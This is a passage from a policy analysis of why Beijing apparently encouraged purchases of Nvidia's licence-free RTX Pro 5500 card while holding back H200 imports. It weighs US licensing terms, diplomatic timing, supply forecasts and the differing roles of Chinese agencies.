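Stopping imports later could also cost Chinese companies money. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that in January Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance from Chinese buyers of the H200, and describes this as protection against cancellations ordered by Beijing. It isn't clear whether the same terms apply to the RTX Pro 5500. If they do, a company that had paid for 100,000 cards before the ministry withdrew its approval would have $1.1 billion tied up in hardware it could not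 import.

### Avoiding Washington's conditions

DoNews argued that the card is easier for Chinese buyers to purchase because it complies with US rules, whereas each H200 sale needs approval from Washington. Beijing may like the card for the same reason, provided Nvidia can in fact sell it without a licence.

Some commentators blame the American terms for holding up the H200. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Why Chinese Firms Are Holding Back Nvidia H200 Purchases Despite US Approval* argues that China paused imports because of strict verification, revenue sharing and limits on volume. According to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, the deal would remain stuck until Beijing accepted the licensing terms and an unusual arrangement for routing the chips through the United States.

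The licences were restrictive. By 11 May 2026 Washington had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year.

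| Company | Chips approved by Washington |
| --- | --- |
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Tencent's figure is higher than the limits of 75,000 or 100,000 per buyer that the press had reported, perhaps because its subsidiaries applied separately.

The table also shows a drawback of licences unrelated to volume. Exporters applying for one must tell the US government who is buying and how many chips they want, and Congress can publish the answers, whereas a sale that needs no licence would create no such record. The US Defense Department has identified all four of these companies as having ties to the Chinese military, and they would presumably prefer not to have that repeated alongside their chip orders. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the order details in November, too late to have influenced the ministry's signal.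 But the Bureau of Industry and Security told ABC News that it had long been open with Congress about H200 licensing, so Chinese officials could have expected a similar disclosure.

Beijing's past decisions again fit this explanation poorly. Beijing blocked both the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX 5090D V2, which Nvidia had designed to stay within US limits. It also approved more than 400,000 H200s two weeks after Washington published its conditions in January, and then added its own conditions. American terms probably slowed some H200 purchases and help explain why companies are keen on the new card. But if officials had mainly wanted to avoid those terms, they would have treated the earlier cards more favourably.

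The card needs no licence, but its supply is still not secure. Washington could restrict it by letter, as it did the H20. Nvidia could also choose to stop selling it, as it did in November with H200 shipments that the US government had approved. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board may also come to worry about how selling three million workstation cards looks in Washington.

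For now, the US government seems content with the existing limits on individual chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", although he was talking about older Nvidia chips. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation.

### Was it a gesture to Washington?

Liu's story appeared on 27 September, the same month as Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. Beijing had some reason to offer Washington a favour on chips, because Trump had complained that China was refusing to buy chips he had agreed to sell. The two governments had bargained over chips before. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of US technology controls, says the Trump administration framed its July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales again as a bargaining chip. This time Beijing would have been offering access to its market, rather than Washington offering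 access to a product.

No analyst is known to have argued that the RTX Pro 5500 signal was such an offer, so the case for it rests on the timing. That is weak evidence, because Nvidia unveiled the card in September and the ministry could hardly have asked companies about it much earlier. High-level visits were also common that year. Trump also went to Beijing in May and travelled to Asia in November. If a gesture can come up to two weeks before or after a visit, these three trips cover about 12 weeks of the year, so a decision made at a random time would have had almost a one in four chance of falling within them.

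Beijing's earlier decisions are mixed evidence on whether it approves chips as a courtesy to visitors. It approved the first large batch of H200s while Jensen Huang was visiting China in January, according to Reuters. That approval may have been a courtesy, but the government blocked the RTX 5090D V2 on the day Trump's delegation, which included Huang, left Beijing.

Little in the known diplomatic agenda supports the idea. Officials from both countries were planning talks on AI for mid-September, with Bessent expected to lead the American side. According to Pao, the topics were AI-directed cyberattacks, the sharing of threat intelligence between laboratories, and American complaints that Chinese firms were copying US models. Purchases of Nvidia chips were not among them. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, has said that the two governments did not discuss chip controls.

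Greer's statement doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns the American restrictions and Beijing could allow more imports without discussing them with anyone. But a government making a concession normally wants the other side to notice, and the ministry announced nothing.

Approving the H200 would also have been a much better gift to Washington. Trump had complained about that chip, the US government takes 25 per cent of each sale, and Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of them to sell. The US government has no known share in sales of the new card, which would not ship in quantity until the following year. Diplomacy may have affected which week the ministry spoke to companies, but it poorly explains why the ministry chose this card.

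### Did officials know that few cards would come?

Approving the RTX Pro 5500 would have been an easy decision if the ministry knew that Nvidia could deliver only a few cards. Companies would be grateful for the permission, and Chinese chipmakers would lose few sales to the imports.

There is no sign that officials knew this in September. The figure circulating then implied about two million cards a year for China, and the much lower forecasts from Reuters and Bloomberg came only in October and November.

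The ministry would not have learned of the supply shortage from its questions to companies, because they were reporting how many cards they wanted, not how many Nvidia could make. Officials could have asked Nvidia or its Chinese partners about supply, but there is no report that they did. They might well have guessed that the card would be scarce, since AI hardware was short worldwide, but that doesn't mean they expected Nvidia to fill only 1 per cent of the orders over several months.

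If officials knew to expect no more than 300,000 cards, the shortage of Chinese chips becomes a weaker explanation for the signal, because even that many would add little to what Huawei was already expected to produce. The ministry would have needed another reason, such as winning goodwill from the companies. If it expected two million, it could reasonably have hoped to ease the shortage, but it was also putting Chinese chipmakers' sales at real risk.

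The ministry could have reduced that risk by planning to limit purchases itself. The reported ceiling for the H200 was under 200,000 chips. If the ministry planned a similar limit for the new card, it didn't need to know how many Nvidia could make, and ByteDance's reported interest in a million cards didn't indicate how many Beijing would allow.

### Different agencies, different priorities

Beijing may have treated the two products differently simply because different officials made the decisions. The CAC is responsible for security, so it has little to lose by refusing a foreign chip and could be blamed for approving one that turned out to have a backdoor. The industry ministry is responsible for chipmakers such as Huawei and for many of the companies that can't get enough chips. It therefore has more reason to compromise, and allowing this card would help those companies without taking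 many sales from Huawei, whose chips are sold out.

This explanation is an inference from the agencies' responsibilities, and it fits the record fairly well. The CAC stopped the RTX Pro 6000D, the NDRC decided on H200 purchases case by case, and the industry ministry encouraged buyers of the RTX Pro 5500. It is also the only explanation here that doesn't depend on a difference between the chips.

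However, the division of labour may not be so clear. The industry ministry joined the campaign against Nvidia's chips in 2025. For its reports on the H200, Reuters asked the industry and commerce ministries for comment in January, and the industry ministry and the NDRC in November. Its reporters evidently thought the industry ministry had some say over the H200 too. If they were right, the same ministry encouraged purchases of the RTX Pro 5500 and helped hold back the H200, so its reasons must have been at least partly about the products.

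Customs clearance in 2027 may help show whether the industry ministry acted with the CAC's agreement. Customs officers coordinated with the CAC when they began checking Nvidia shipments in 2025, so cards the ministry had approved could still be held at the border if the CAC had not agreed. Smooth clearance would suggest that the agencies had agreed, perhaps before the ministry spoke to any company.

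### There may be no settled policy

Beijing's handling of the H200 casts some doubt on the assumption, shared by all these explanations, that it had a consistent reason for treating the two products differently. Officials discouraged purchases in January without saying whether the measure was temporary or applied only to some buyers, according to Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026). They approved the first large batch about two weeks later. In March Huang said Nvidia had orders from many Chinese companies and could restart production, but none of the chips had arrived by May.

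MERICS described the "fundamental ambiguities in both Beijing and Washington" as unresolved, but Outlook Business' *China Tears Down Its Wall on Nvidia's H200 AI Chips* called Beijing's reluctance a deliberate policy to support domestic chips rather than bureaucratic delay. Both could be right, since a government can be firmly committed to self-sufficiency without having decided how many foreign chips to allow in the meantime.

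The ministry still seemed to be making up its mind in September. It asked companies what they wanted before any rule for the card was known to exist, but it had also told some of them that it intended to approve their purchases.

This explanation is hard to test because almost any sequence of decisions would fit it. It would become less plausible if Beijing published criteria or treated Nvidia's next workstation card the same way as this one. Until then, it remains possible that officials never compared the RTX Pro 5500 with the H200, and dealt with each chip when companies asked for it, under whatever pressure was greatest at the time.
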